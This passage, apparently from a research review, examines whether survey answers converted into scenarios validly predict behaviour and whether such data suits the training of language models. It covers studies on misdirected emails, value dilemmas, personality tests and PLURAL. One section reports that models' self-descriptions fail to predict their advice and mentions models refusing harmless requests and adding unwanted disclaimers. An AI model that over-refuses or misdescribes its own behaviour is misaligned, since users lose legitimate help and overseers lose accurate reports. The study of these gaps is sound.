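Other benchmarks use simpler acts. In *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, Petzold and Wolbring randomly assigned 280 students in Mannheim to two groups. One group received an email that was clearly meant for someone else. It told a student with a German or an Arabic name that they had won a scholarship, worth either 897 euros a month or 100 euros a month for books, and had a month to accept it. The other group saw a picture of the email and said how likely they would be to tell the sender about the mistake.

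Of the students who saw the picture, 66.5% said they would definitely reply. Only 37.9% of those who received the email replied. Some emails may have ended up in spam folders, which would make the students look less helpful than they were.

In both groups, the larger scholarship made people more willing to help, and the recipient's name made no clear difference. Petzold and Wolbring conclude that vignettes can show which features matter, even if they can't show how many people will act. The evidence that the effects are similar in size is weaker. The larger scholarship raised the rate of real replies by about 20 percentage points but stated willingness by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and with 140 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether this difference was due to chance.

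None of these comparisons shows whether a person's answer predicts that person's behaviour, which is closer to what respondent-level validity requires. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, tested this in Hungary. Respondents rated how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data in various hypothetical studies. Nine months later, 769 of them received an invitation to a real study of this kind.

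The correlation between willingness and donating was .28. About 35% of people with the highest willingness score donated their data, compared with about 8% of those with the lowest. The correlation is similar to those of .30 or less that led Wicker to doubt the value of attitudes in 1969, although here the question was about the act itself.

People also seem to have had different reasons for saying yes than for donating. Openness to experience and attitudes to privacy were closely related to saying yes. Education was unrelated to saying yes but strongly related to donating, with predicted donation rates of under 10% for the least educated and over 30% for graduates. To donate, people had to download files from Facebook and Google and upload them to a website. Many probably gave up because this was difficult, so their failure to donate is weak evidence about whether they approved of donating.

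Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 rural residents of China about land disputes and also found errors in both levels and effects. The vignettes overstated how many people would turn to the law, especially for costly steps such as petitioning the government or going to court. Estimates of how political connections and legal knowledge affect what people do also differed significantly between the vignettes and the real-world data.

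The best-known comparison in hiring is Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian's *Walking the Talk?* (2005), which examined what American employers said about hiring ex-offenders and how they treated applicants with a criminal record. According to Forster and Neugebauer, employers who had sounded open to the idea in a telephone survey did not act accordingly. However, the survey asked how likely they were to hire such a person, while the field experiment recorded whether they called the applicant back. Pickett adds that it is hard to remember a detailed vignette read out over the telephone.

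People sometimes behave differently from how they say they would without clearly behaving worse. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets gave people a real version of a famous moral dilemma. Participants could let five mice receive a painful electric shock or give the shock to a single mouse instead. They did not know that the shock was fake. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who believed it was real. Participants' answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did in the real version, but did predict some of how they felt and thought about the decision.

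### Norms and costs

Petzold and Wolbring suggested that vignettes fail to predict behaviour when the respectable answer is easy to give but hard to act on. For example, an employer can easily say they would hire an ex-offender but may feel that doing so is a risk. When the respectable act is easy, such as replying to an email, the same features should affect both survey answers and behaviour.

Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, have since applied this idea to 16 validation studies on subjects including hiring, deviant behaviour, corporate compliance and digital privacy. They found that vignettes often identify the right causes when the behaviour requires little sacrifice or social norms are weak, even though they overstate how many people will act. When norms are strong and the behaviour requires a large sacrifice, as in hiring discrimination,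 vignettes tend to be wrong about both how many people will act and how each factor affects their behaviour.

This explanation is sensible and fits the Mannheim emails and the Chinese lawsuits, but it fits the German employers less well. Their invitation rates were close in the two experiments, and the survey was wrong about college, where there is hardly a norm to violate.

The Swiss votes pose a different problem for the framework. Petzold and Wolbring group them with choices such as buying a used car, most of which seem to involve few normative expectations. But Hainmueller and colleagues considered their study a particularly hard test for surveys, partly because respondents might hide discrimination to seem politically correct. The low effort of voting doesn't resolve the problem, because it should also have made it easy for people to follow the norm against discrimination, and they didn't.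 If researchers can classify a case either way once they know the result, the framework hasn't explained it. For a stronger test, researchers would classify the norms and effort involved in new cases before anyone collects the data.

Builders can still use the framework to sort scenarios roughly. A scenario about which charity to support, or how to phrase a condolence letter, should cause fewer problems than one about refusing a promotion or reporting a colleague. The holiday scenario falls in between because voting for a policy at work requires little sacrifice, but "support" may sound like the tolerant answer, especially if the text mentions colleagues of other faiths.

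### Levels and effects in a training set

Whether training data needs the right levels or the right effects depends on which answers it compares. We can write the score of a course of action as

score = c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the xs are features of the situation, the bs are their weights, and c is how ready people are to act at all. If people exaggerate their general helpfulness in surveys, c is too high. If they hide their attitude to a particular feature, its b is wrong.

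Suppose a user has received two misdirected emails, one about the large scholarship and the other about the small one, and asks a model which to deal with first. Both answers involve replying to a stranger, so both scores contain the same c, which cancels when we subtract one score from the other. So the data only needs the right effects, and the Mannheim survey would rank the large scholarship first, as the real replies do.

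If the user asks whether to reply at all, only one of the two answers contains c. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the Mannheim students' stated intentions imply a gap of ln(.665/.335), or about 0.7, in favour of replying. Their behaviour implies a gap of ln(.379/.621), or about −0.5. A developer who trained on majority choices would therefore teach the model to recommend replying if they used the stated intentions, and not replying if they used the behaviour.

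An error of a given size does more harm near an even split because it is more likely to change which outcome is more common. The best Swiss design underestimated rejections by 16 points, but acceptance was more common in both the survey and actual behaviour. In Mannheim the error was 29 points, and the majority choice in the survey differed from what most people did.

Many converted scenarios offer a choice between acting and not acting, or between supporting a change and opposing it. Builders therefore can't rely on the finding that vignettes often get the effects right. They could reduce the problem by writing more pairs in which both options involve the same kind of act, such as two ways to divide the holidays or two jobs with different hours. This wouldn't help if respondents hid their view of the feature that differs between the options, as the German recruiters may have done with applicants'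 names.

Getting the effects right also matters for transfer. A model that learns the correct weight for a factor, such as the number of people a decision affects, can apply that weight to situations the data never covered. If it has learned only how often people say yes, it has little information to use when the details change.

### Whether behaviour is the right standard

So far, a mismatch with behaviour has counted as an error in the survey. That makes more sense for a researcher who wants to forecast votes or callbacks than for a developer who wants a model to follow people's considered judgment, meaning what they would endorse after thinking it over with the relevant facts.

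If a model that helps a company decide whom to interview were trained on what the German employers did, it would learn to mark down people with Turkish names. The same employers' survey answers contain no such penalty, and most people would surely want the model to follow the survey, even if the answers were insincere. Similarly, a student who receives someone else's scholarship letter should tell the sender, whether or not most students do.

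However, vignettes don't guarantee fair judgments. The best Swiss design reproduced the voters' discrimination almost perfectly, so a model that learned from it would discriminate too. In the pay study, the general question produced the more defensible answer and the vignettes brought out the bias. A builder who replaced "sex should not matter" with the ratings from 26,207 vignettes would be training the model on how respondents judge particular cases instead of on the principle that nearly all of them endorse.

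This matters for some of the labels that earlier sections counted as wrong. In the threshold model, a moderately religious employee had a 27% chance of refusing a promotion that would mean working every Sunday, so "refuse" was usually the wrong label. But the employee might take the job and later think they should have refused it. If the AI is meant to advise people according to their own values, "refuse" could be the better label for that employee.

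However, people who act against a stated attitude have not always given in to temptation. Another employee with the same attitude to religion might take the promotion because it would pay for a child's medical treatment, and stand by that decision. Researchers couldn't distinguish these two employees from the survey item or from a record of what they did, since both took the job.

Behaviour can also be useful evidence of judgment. People who have to live with a decision often think harder about it and notice things that a vignette leaves out. The participants who believed that five mice were about to suffer may have taken the animals' pain more seriously than those who only imagined it. When a model acts on someone's behalf, that person's past conduct can also be a warning that their survey answers may not match what they would do. If an assistant uploaded a user's private messages because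 the user had once rated "willingness to share data" a 10, it would be relying on an answer that about two thirds of the people who gave it did not act on.

Forster and Neugebauer recommend factorial surveys for studying norms and judgments, which is what Rossi intended them for. On that view, the failures to predict hiring are weak evidence against using vignettes to find out what people think employers should do. But we then can't check the answers against behaviour, because votes and job offers don't record a person's considered judgment.

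A builder should at least decide which question the preferred option answers. "What would you do?", "What should someone in this position do?" and "What would you want an assistant to advise?" can have different answers. The answers probably coincide for most people in the holiday scenario, since people tend to vote for the policy they think should be adopted. They may well differ in the promotion scenario, where a respondent who says "I would take it, but I shouldn't" has given two answers that support opposite labels.

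## Studies that gave the same respondents both items and scenarios

The simplest way to check a converted label is to give the same person both the survey item and the scenario and compare the two answers, which requires neither a theory of attitudes nor a record of later behavior. Dang and colleagues, who wrote the holiday scenario, have tried this with real World Values Survey items. Their study is the closest we have to a direct test of respondent-level validity, but it is small, and its results are less encouraging than they first appear.

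### Ten survey items in Vietnam

Dang and colleagues chose ten items that researchers use to place countries on a cultural map, such as how important God is in your life and whether most people can be trusted. A language model wrote scenarios set in families, workplaces and legal disputes, each posing a dilemma with two options that represent opposite ends of an item's scale. They kept 600 scenarios and set half aside for testing.

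Two people and a second language model then checked the 300 test scenarios. A scenario passed if it fitted the survey topic, didn't favour either option and seemed realistic. By majority vote, 296 passed (98.7%).

The high pass rate is weaker evidence of content validity than it looks, because the raters disagreed about which scenarios to reject. The published agreement figures imply that the two raters rejected 38 scenarios between them and never the same one, so their agreement was no better than chance. Dang and colleagues correctly note that chance-corrected agreement tends to be low when almost everything passes, but if both raters had been noticing real faults, they should have noticed some of the same ones. The pass rate may mostly show that people seldom object to a plausible scenario.

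Next, 65 people in Vietnam answered the ten survey items and 30 scenarios, three for each item. For each item, Dang and colleagues used a regression to estimate whether a person's answer to the item predicted which option they chose. They also calculated the rank correlation between the item answer and an "alignment count" from 0 to 3. The p-values below are adjusted for testing ten items.

| Item | Rank correlation | p (correlation) | p (regression) |
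|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God | .65 | below .001 | .836 |
| Respect for authority | .58 | below .001 | .897 |
| Homosexuality | .57 | below .001 | below .001 |
| Children's autonomy | .41 | .002 | .633 |
| Happiness | .20 | .191 | .632 |
| Signing petitions | .13 | .436 | .534 |
| National pride | .12 | .436 | .633 |
| Abortion | .07 | .580 | .001 |
| Security or self-expression | −.11 | .436 | .838 |
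| Trust | −.30 | .034 | .534 |

Six of the ten items reached significance on at least one of the two tests, which Dang and colleagues take as support for their scenarios. Only the item on homosexuality reached significance on both tests.

### What the minus sign means

One of the six is trust, with a correlation of −.30. Dang and colleagues' scale runs from "be very careful" at the low end to "most people can be trusted" at the high end. If the alignment count is the number of times someone chose the trusting option, then people who said that most people can be trusted chose it less often than people who said you have to be careful. A significant result in the wrong direction is evidence against the trust scenarios. (The World Values Survey itself gives the trusting answer the lower number, so a forgotten reversal could also produce a minus sign. But Dang and colleagues describe their scores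 as directional, which suggests they did reverse it.)

Dang and colleagues give the range of the alignment count but don't define it, so it might instead be the number of choices that matched the respondent's own answer to the item. In that case, the minus sign would mean that trusting people's choices matched their answers less often than careful people's did. This would happen if most respondents chose the cautious option regardless of what they had said about trust.

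If the count does record matches, the high correlations still don't show that the survey item predicts people's choices. Suppose all 65 respondents chose the secular option in all three scenarios about God. Knowing someone's survey answer would then not help predict their choices. But people who had said God is unimportant would get three matches, and people who had said God is very important would get none, so the correlation between the survey answers and the count would be very high.

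Something like this would explain why the God and authority items have the two highest correlations in the table, even though the regression found no sign that either predicts choices. It would also explain why the correlation for abortion is almost zero, even though the regression found a clear relationship. The two tests would be unlikely to disagree this much if the count simply recorded choices for one side.

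The study can be scored in two ways, depending on what the count records. If it records choices for one side, five items have some evidence in their favour (God, authority, homosexuality, autonomy and abortion) and trust has evidence against it. If it records matches, which fits the numbers better, only the regression tests whether the labels are right, and only homosexuality and abortion pass. Even for those two, Dang and colleagues report p-values but not the strength or direction of the relationship.

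These two items probably did best because a scenario can hardly be about a specific issue like abortion without mentioning it. A scenario about "respect for authority" could involve almost any situation.

Dang and colleagues offer reasons for some of the failures. The happiness item measures how happy people are, but its scenarios made them choose between happiness and duty, and a happy person can also be dutiful. The item on security and self-expression is about priorities for the country, while its scenarios were about a person's own life. The national pride scenarios set nationalism against cosmopolitanism, which is a different subject from pride in one's country.

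The raters were supposed to catch these faults of content, but by majority vote they passed all 150 scenarios for the five items on happiness, trust, petitions, homosexuality, and security or self-expression. Of those items, only the one on homosexuality had a significant positive correlation.

The study is too small to show that the other items have no relationship with their scenarios. With 65 people, a correlation of .13 is compatible with a true value from about −.1 to .4, and three scenarios per item measure each person's preferences only roughly.

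### Values and Reddit dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used many more scenarios per person. The researchers recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. These participants each filled in a 40-item questionnaire about Schwartz's ten basic values and then answered about 110 dilemmas from the VALACT-15K dataset.

The dilemmas were posts by Reddit users asking for advice. Two language models wrote an action to express each of the ten values, and each question offered four of these actions. In one post, a separated parent complains that their three-year-old son's father plans to take the boy to a new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, although the parents had agreed to discuss such introductions first. The options are to insist on being consulted, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on how much fun the boy will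 have, or remind the father of the family's traditions.

Experts identified the action for a given value 91.3% of the time, so content validity was quite good. But the meeting is also the obvious practical step, and many parents would choose it whatever their values.

Responses to the questionnaire and the scenarios correlated at .41. Huang and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, but both measures recorded answers to questions, not actions.

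More importantly, the figure compares group averages. Huang and colleagues averaged the 47 people's ratings of each value and how often they chose each value's action, then correlated the ten questionnaire averages with the ten scenario averages. With so few points, a correlation of .41 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.3 to .8, if we treat the ten values as a random sample.

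Even a precise correlation between averages wouldn't show a builder how many labels are right. Suppose that people who value tradition more than others also choose traditional actions more often, and that the same holds for the other nine values. The questionnaire would then be a good guide to how individuals differ. But if the language models wrote unappealing traditional actions and attractive benevolent ones, the group averages could still be almost unrelated. The group correlation can also be high even if nobody's ratings predict their choices, because most people rate benevolence above power and prefer kind actions to domineering ones.

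There is some reason to think that how the options were written drove the averages. Ten language models answered the same kind of questions, and their average choices correlated at .99 with the human averages, although individual people differed enormously.

The study also took its scenarios from Reddit posts, not from the questionnaire's items. It therefore tests whether a general profile of values carries over to other people's dilemmas, and is not strictly a test of converting items into scenarios.

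The study's test of consistency may be its most useful result for builders. Participants saw five dilemmas twice in the same session, with the options in a different order, and gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. If the two answers were independent, no fixed label could match these people's choices more than about 83% of the time (the square root of .694), so a label that matches 75% of choices would be within about 8 points of that limit.

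### Good values, opposite advice

Training data contains pairs of chatbot answers rather than bare options, and people may judge an answer by more than the action it recommends. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in Britain and the United States a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then showed them chatbot replies to eight everyday dilemmas. This design is fairly close to the check that a converted dataset such as PLURAL would need.

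Finding eight suitable dilemmas was hard. Park and colleagues started with 200 and had two language models assign a value to each side. The models' labels matched on the broad conflict in 172 dilemmas, but only 18 met all the conditions, such as a close fit to the same two opposing values and room for reasonable disagreement. A builder who converts every survey item into a dilemma between two values is probably including many that would fail these conditions.

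For each dilemma, Park and colleagues compared the participant's scores on the two values and called the option linked to the higher score "value-favored". This is essentially how a conversion rule assigns a label. They then showed three replies:

- one recommended the value-favored option and argued for it from the participant's preferred value
- one recommended the same option but argued from the opposing value
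- one argued from the preferred value but recommended the opposite option

When participants chose which advisor they would rather ask, they picked the last kind of reply about 40% of the time and each of the other two about 30% of the time. Those two both recommended the value-favored option, so participants chose a reply recommending it in roughly 60% of cases, compared with the 67% expected from picking at random.

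That's a poor result for the labels, but it doesn't show that people reject the option their values favor. Someone may want an advisor who shares their values but challenges their conclusion. When participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, including drafting messages and acting on their behalf, their preferences shifted towards advisors that matched both their values and the favored decision. The share who wanted no advisor at all also rose, from 12% for a consultation to 38% when the advisor would act for them.

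Park and colleagues do not treat the value-favored option as a prediction of what a participant would choose, because the same value can lead to different actions. In one of their examples, a parent who puts family first must decide between a promotion and more time with the children. One reply recommends keeping the time because being present is how you care for your children, and another recommends the promotion because the extra money will help you care for them in the long run. Human readers who didn't know the intended answers could usually recognise the same value in both kinds of reply. Marking only the first as the "family" answer therefore assumes a position on a question that the respondent never considered.

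One response is to score actions on each value instead of treating the value as a label, so that an action can serve one value and harm another. *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored every possible action from −1 to +1 on six values, such as security and fairness, and combined these scores with a person's own ratings of the six. In a test with 40 people who rated the values and then made choices in 11 household scenarios, the system matched their choices better than several general language models did. But this comparison doesn't show how much the personal ratings contributed, because a system could do well just by choosing actions that most people like.

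### Personality tests written by a language model

Psychologists have more experience than builders of training data at turning statements into scenarios. A situational judgment test describes situations and asks people what they would do. In 2018, Mussel and colleagues wrote one in German, with 22 scenarios for each of five traits. In one scenario, you are giving a presentation when two colleagues start laughing and whispering. You get a point for self-consciousness if you would check your clothes or lose your train of thought, but not if you would carry on or ask whether something was unclear.

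Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, had GPT-4 write eight scenarios in Chinese for each of the same traits and used all 40 without editing. 443 people responded to the scenarios and also rated eight ordinary statements per trait from an established personality questionnaire.

| Trait | Correlation between scenarios and statements | Same scenarios two weeks later | Estimated accuracy of a label for one scenario |
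|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | .68 | .58 | 66% |
| Gregariousness | .67 | .77 | 68% |
| Openness to ideas | .48 | .41 | 61% |
| Self-discipline | .44 | .65 | 59% |
| Compliance | .36 | .52 | 57% |

These are the most convincing results from human respondents in favour of conversion. A correlation of .68 between two quite different formats is high, and it was obtained with unedited text from a language model.

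The last column is a rough calculation of what the correlations would mean for preference pairs, where each label concerns a single scenario. The published correlations use the sum of eight scenarios. For one scenario, the correlation is

r(one) = r(eight) × √((1 + 7ρ) / 8)

where ρ is the average correlation between two scenarios for the same trait. For self-consciousness, the test's internal consistency of .75 implies that ρ is about .27, so a correlation of .68 for eight scenarios falls to about .41 for one. Suppose that half of the respondents choose each side of a scenario, and that a builder labels people according to whether they are above or below the middle of the questionnaire scores. The share of correct labels is then about (1 + 0.8 × .41) / 2, or 66%. The 0.8 allows for what the builder loses by cutting the scores in two.

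Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. So a correlation can look strong even if one label in three is wrong, and for compliance the labels would be barely more accurate than guessing. The test measures people well because it adds up each person's eight choices. As an earlier section explained, adding up labels that all come from the same answer doesn't have that effect.

Most of the difference between statements and scenarios seems to remain even when people write the scenarios instead of a language model, at least for gregariousness. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Krumm and colleagues, in which scenarios written by GPT-3.5 correlated with respondents' self-descriptions at .64 and scenarios written by people correlated at .69.

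The compliance scenarios correlated less strongly with the statements about compliance (.36) than with those about gregariousness or openness to ideas (both .39). People's choices in these scenarios may have had as much to do with confidence around others as with willingness to give in.

Expert ratings would have only partly predicted the test results. In a separate part of the study, psychology doctoral students rated 200 new scenarios that ChatGPT-5 wrote for the same traits. Compliance got the lowest rating for how well the situations captured the trait, which matched the test results. But gregariousness was rated second lowest and openness to ideas highest, although gregariousness did much better than openness to ideas in the test. This comparison is loose because a different model wrote the rated scenarios.

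Li and colleagues argue that correlations can be moderate even if the scenarios are sound. On one theory, situational judgment tests partly measure whether people know when a kind of behaviour is useful, as well as how strongly they tend towards it. The standard questionnaire predicted most other measures, such as aggression and game addiction, better than the scenarios did, but those measures also used agree/disagree statements, which gives the questionnaire an unfair advantage.

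Social values will probably not convert as well as these traits. Statements about personality typically describe how a person behaves or reacts, and so do the scenarios. Respondents also don't have to weigh a trait such as self-consciousness against something else they want, such as a higher salary. In addition, the World Values Survey often has just one item on a subject, while Li and colleagues had eight statements for each trait.

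### Language models as respondents

Researchers have also given both items and scenarios to language models to find out whether a model's description of itself predicts what it does. The most careful conversion of items into scenarios in this work is STAR, a Google project. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes it in unusual detail.

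The researchers collected 332 statements from published questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Removing duplicates and filler left 260. Before anyone wrote a scenario, they also dropped every statement that couldn't become a piece of advice, such as "I sweat when anxious", which nobody can choose to do. This removed 40% of the 260, leaving 155.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also added a step between statement and scenario. One questionnaire item is the statement that when I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes. If a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam, a model could put itself in the user's shoes and recommend sleep, or in the friend's shoes and recommend helping. They therefore rewrote each statement as a general recommendation, in this case that a person who is upset with someone should try to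 see the other person's side. This changes the meaning from a description of oneself to advice for others, but at least the change is explicit.

The language model Gemini 3 wrote 16 scenarios for each recommendation, 2,480 in all. Each scenario includes one action that supports the recommendation and one that opposes it. Gemini 3 was instructed to make the supporting action the better choice in some scenarios and the worse choice in others, and to leave the rest open. This is a sensible way to vary how hard it is to act on an attitude, which many conversions do not control.

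Three people checked every scenario, and any scenario that drew an objection was removed, leaving 2,262. To test whether the checkers were paying attention, Taubenfeld and colleagues gave them 100 scenarios paired with the wrong statements. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, and the mismatched pairs that passed happened to make sense. This is much better evidence than a pass rate alone, because it shows that the checkers could recognise a scenario on the wrong subject. It doesn't show that they would notice a subtler change, such as the shift from a country's priorities to a person's own.

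Ten other people then said which action was preferable in each scenario, and their choices divided almost evenly between supporting and opposing the statements. They preferred the empathetic action 42% of the time. The scenarios deliberately included many where empathy was a bad idea, so this result doesn't mean that they didn't value empathy. If a builder had labelled every scenario based on a general endorsement of empathy, most of the labels would have contradicted these people's choices.

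Finally, 25 language models rated their agreement with the recommendations and gave advice in the scenarios. They could answer in their own words but had to recommend one action, and another model identified that action. To compare the advice with the self-reports, Taubenfeld and colleagues used only scenarios on which people disagreed, so that an obviously right answer wouldn't hide a model's own tendency.

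The models' self-reports poorly predicted their advice in the scenarios. Every model's self-rating for impulsiveness was in the lower half of the scale, yet most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models with higher self-ratings on a trait than others often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement sometimes went with less support for it in the matching scenarios.

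The result for impulsiveness is weaker than it seems, because the midpoint of a rating scale isn't equivalent to giving impulsive advice 50% of the time. Someone can sincerely believe in thinking before acting and still recommend acting fast in most cases where the choice is close. The failure to rank the models correctly is harder to dismiss.

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) considered whether questionnaires for humans are the wrong tool for language models. He wrote a questionnaire about things the models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. It had 240 statements to rate and 60 scenarios, each with four possible responses. On matching subjects, the models' scores from the statements and the scenarios correlated at −.067 on average. Knowing which models described themselves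 as wordy, for example, did not help predict which would choose the wordier response in a scenario.

Random noise in the ratings can't explain this, because models gave almost the same profile when they took the questionnaire again. Contreras also had 151 people rate the models' replies to ordinary requests. These ratings had an average correlation of .09 with the models' self-descriptions. Wordiness had the highest correlation, .40, but even that could be due to chance.

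He also found that the models' self-descriptions of how responsive they were to users correlated at .53 with ratings by language-model judges but at only .18 with ratings by people. This should worry anyone who uses a language model to check a conversion, because someone relying on the judges would have thought the self-descriptions were fairly accurate.

### How the format changes the gap

The size of these gaps depends partly on which answers are available. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to compare 16 values in the abstract, two at a time, and then to choose actions in dilemmas where the same values conflicted. For each model, they correlated the value rankings from the two methods.

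At first the models had to choose one option in every comparison. Then Mahajan and colleagues let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons and left those answers out of the ranking. The correlations rose considerably, from about .2 to about .7 for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B. Presumably many of the forced answers had meant very little, and dropping them left the comparisons on which the model had a firm preference.

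Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas instead lowered the correlations to around zero or below. Many models then answered "depends" so often that few choices remained to rank.

The first result suggests that builders working with human data could try converting only the answers at the ends of a scale, such as "very important" and "not at all important", and dropping the ones in between. The labels would probably improve, but the dataset would then leave out people with moderate views, who make up most of the religious side in Germany. The second result suggests caution about forced choices, because if people would often say "it depends" when given the chance, a preference pair records a decision that many of them wouldn't have made.

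### Why models don't settle the human question

There are good reasons not to read these results as evidence about conversion in general, even though the models got carefully checked scenarios and still failed to match their own statements.

People who say that religion is very important are usually reporting on their lives, such as how they spend their Sundays or what they turn to in a crisis, but a language model has no such life to report on. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour fit the description. If so, the questionnaire answers are inaccurate, and a low correlation between them and the scenario answers is little evidence of whether the scenarios preserved the meaning of the statements.

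Models also differ too little from one another for a questionnaire to predict differences in their choices. In Huang and colleagues' scenarios, the value profiles of any two models correlated at .99 or more, while correlations between two people ranged from −.79 to .98. In STAR, when people were evenly split over a dilemma, a typical model still gave the same advice more than 90% of the time. Models from different developers also mostly agreed with each other, so even a sample of 25 models is far from equivalent to 25 independent respondents.

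Human and model results differ even in the two studies with the most similar designs. Li and colleagues and Contreras both compared ratings of statements with choices in scenarios about the same traits or tendencies. The correlations averaged .53 in Li and colleagues' study of people and about zero in Contreras's study of models. The topics and scenarios also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to who was answering. But if someone had tested Li and colleagues' scenarios only on language models and found no correlation, discarding them would have been a mistake, because people's choices in those scenarios did correlate with their ratings.

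The studies of models are more relevant to transfer. In one STAR scenario, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait. Grok 4, one of the models that had rated itself low on impulsiveness, told the user to book the trip. Teaching a model to answer survey questions correctly may therefore do little to change its advice.

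## Training experiments with data made from survey answers

Several groups have trained language models on survey answers, directly or after converting them, and tested whether the models' advice then changes. It usually does, at least a little. Few of these experiments show whether the new advice is what the survey respondents would want.

### How PLURAL turns answers into advice

To build PLURAL, Agarwal and colleagues started from the joint file of the European and World Values surveys. They recombined the questions that interviewers had asked as a set, such as those on the qualities people want in children, which gave 59 groups. They then sorted the groups using a scheme from the psychologist Milton Rokeach and kept only those about prescriptive beliefs, which concern how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They left out descriptive beliefs, such as whether elections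 are fair, and what they call primitive beliefs, such as belief in God.

The filter is sensible because someone who thinks elections are rigged hasn't said what anyone should do about it. But it leaves room for judgment, and the two coders agreed on only 79.7% of the groups. Agarwal and colleagues kept the 35 groups that at least one coder had called prescriptive, restored six more after a second look, and dropped the other 18, leaving 41. They presumably kept Q6, because interviewers ask it together with questions on family and leisure, which count as prescriptive.

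Agarwal and colleagues then chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the country's mix of sex, age and education. For each respondent and question group, they gave a language model the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers. The model wrote five triplets, each with a user's request for advice, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. They used a second prompt to expand each of the model's short answers into a full reply. They report roughly 500,000 triplets in total, although five triplets for each of 41 question groups and 2,000 people make 410,000.

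Using whole groups of answers is an improvement on converting one item at a time. A model given someone's ratings of family, work and leisure can identify which of them the person ranks highest, though not how much pay would make up for a missed church service.

Other choices make the conversion less faithful. The first prompt told the model to "take sides" and to argue strongly for both answers, so the reply for a respondent who chose "rather important" may be as forceful as the reply for one who chose "very important". The second prompt contained the request and the position to defend, but not the survey answers. If the first step misread a respondent, the second step could not correct the mistake and would argue for the wrong position.

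### A strike after two accidents

One triplet comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. The survey asks people whether they have taken, might take or would never take several kinds of political action, including joining unofficial strikes. She presumably said she would never join one.

In the converted version, a factory worker says that colleagues are planning an unofficial strike for better safety. The worker fears losing the job, but the factory has had two accidents that month. The preferred answer advises against joining and recommends reporting the danger to the personnel department or a government safety agency. It warns that the worker could be fired and that strikes are stressful. The dispreferred answer says that management can't fire everyone and that staying silent guarantees another accident.

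The survey question didn't mention accidents. In the threshold model of choice, suppose a = 1, the woman's attitude to striking is θ = −2, and the difficulty of joining an ordinary strike over pay is b = 1. Her chance of joining it is about 5%, so "would never do" is a fair summary. If two accidents in a month make striking much easier to justify and lower b to −2, her chance rises to 50%, and the label is right only half the time.

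The label could still be right, since someone who dislikes unofficial strikes may welcome a suggestion to contact a safety agency. But only the preferred answer mentions the agency, so a person with nothing against strikes might choose that answer just because its suggestion is more practical. A model trained on this pair could learn to avoid strikes, to trust official channels or to put a steady income before physical safety, but the woman's survey answer is only about strikes.

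The preferred answer also doesn't quite match the request. It tells the worker to think of "your family", though the request mentions no family, and it begins its advice with "based on the position you've shared", though the worker asked what to do without stating a position. That position is probably the one in the second prompt.

In another triplet, an Indian farmer asks whether to keep growing rice in a drought or to switch, as the government wants, to a crop that needs less water. The preferred answer is to switch, because the farmer has a duty to protect the village's water. The dispreferred answer is to keep growing rice, because the farmer has a duty to feed people. Both answers appeal to duty to society, so a respondent who strongly believes in that duty could choose either.

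### Checks on the converted data

Agarwal and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen triplets and judged 49 of them (98%) faithful to the respondent's answers. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as low as about 89%. The check tests whether a reader thinks a triplet follows from the survey answer, and the strike triplet would surely pass. The team also found a few cultural slips, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

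A second check tested whether a simple statistical classifier could identify which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time when given the original survey answers. Agarwal and colleagues then turned each respondent's preferred and dispreferred answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences. Using these averages, the classifier was right 78.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

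However, the language model had information about where each respondent lived. If it tends to write preferred answers about family duty for Indians and about harmony for Japanese people, the classifier will do well even if the model ignored the survey answers. Subtracting the dispreferred answer removes local details that appear in both answers, such as place names, but not a stereotype that appears in only one.

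Agarwal and colleagues also compared the distances between respondents within a country before and after conversion. The distances differed by only about 5% of the average distance, so the converted data contain about as much variety as the survey. This can't show that each respondent's triplets match their own survey answers, though. If someone swapped all the triplets of two Brazilians, the distances in Brazil would be the same.

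No respondent saw a triplet. The survey is anonymous, so nobody could have gone back to the Brazilian woman. But new participants can answer both forms, as Dang and colleagues showed on a small scale.

### Checks on the trained models

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the copies against GLOBE, a study of more than 17,000 middle managers that scores 62 societies on nine dimensions, such as how much a society rewards performance. Each copy answered 900 dilemmas, and another language model scored the answers on GLOBE's scale from 1 to 7. The error was the average distance between these scores and the country's actual GLOBE scores.

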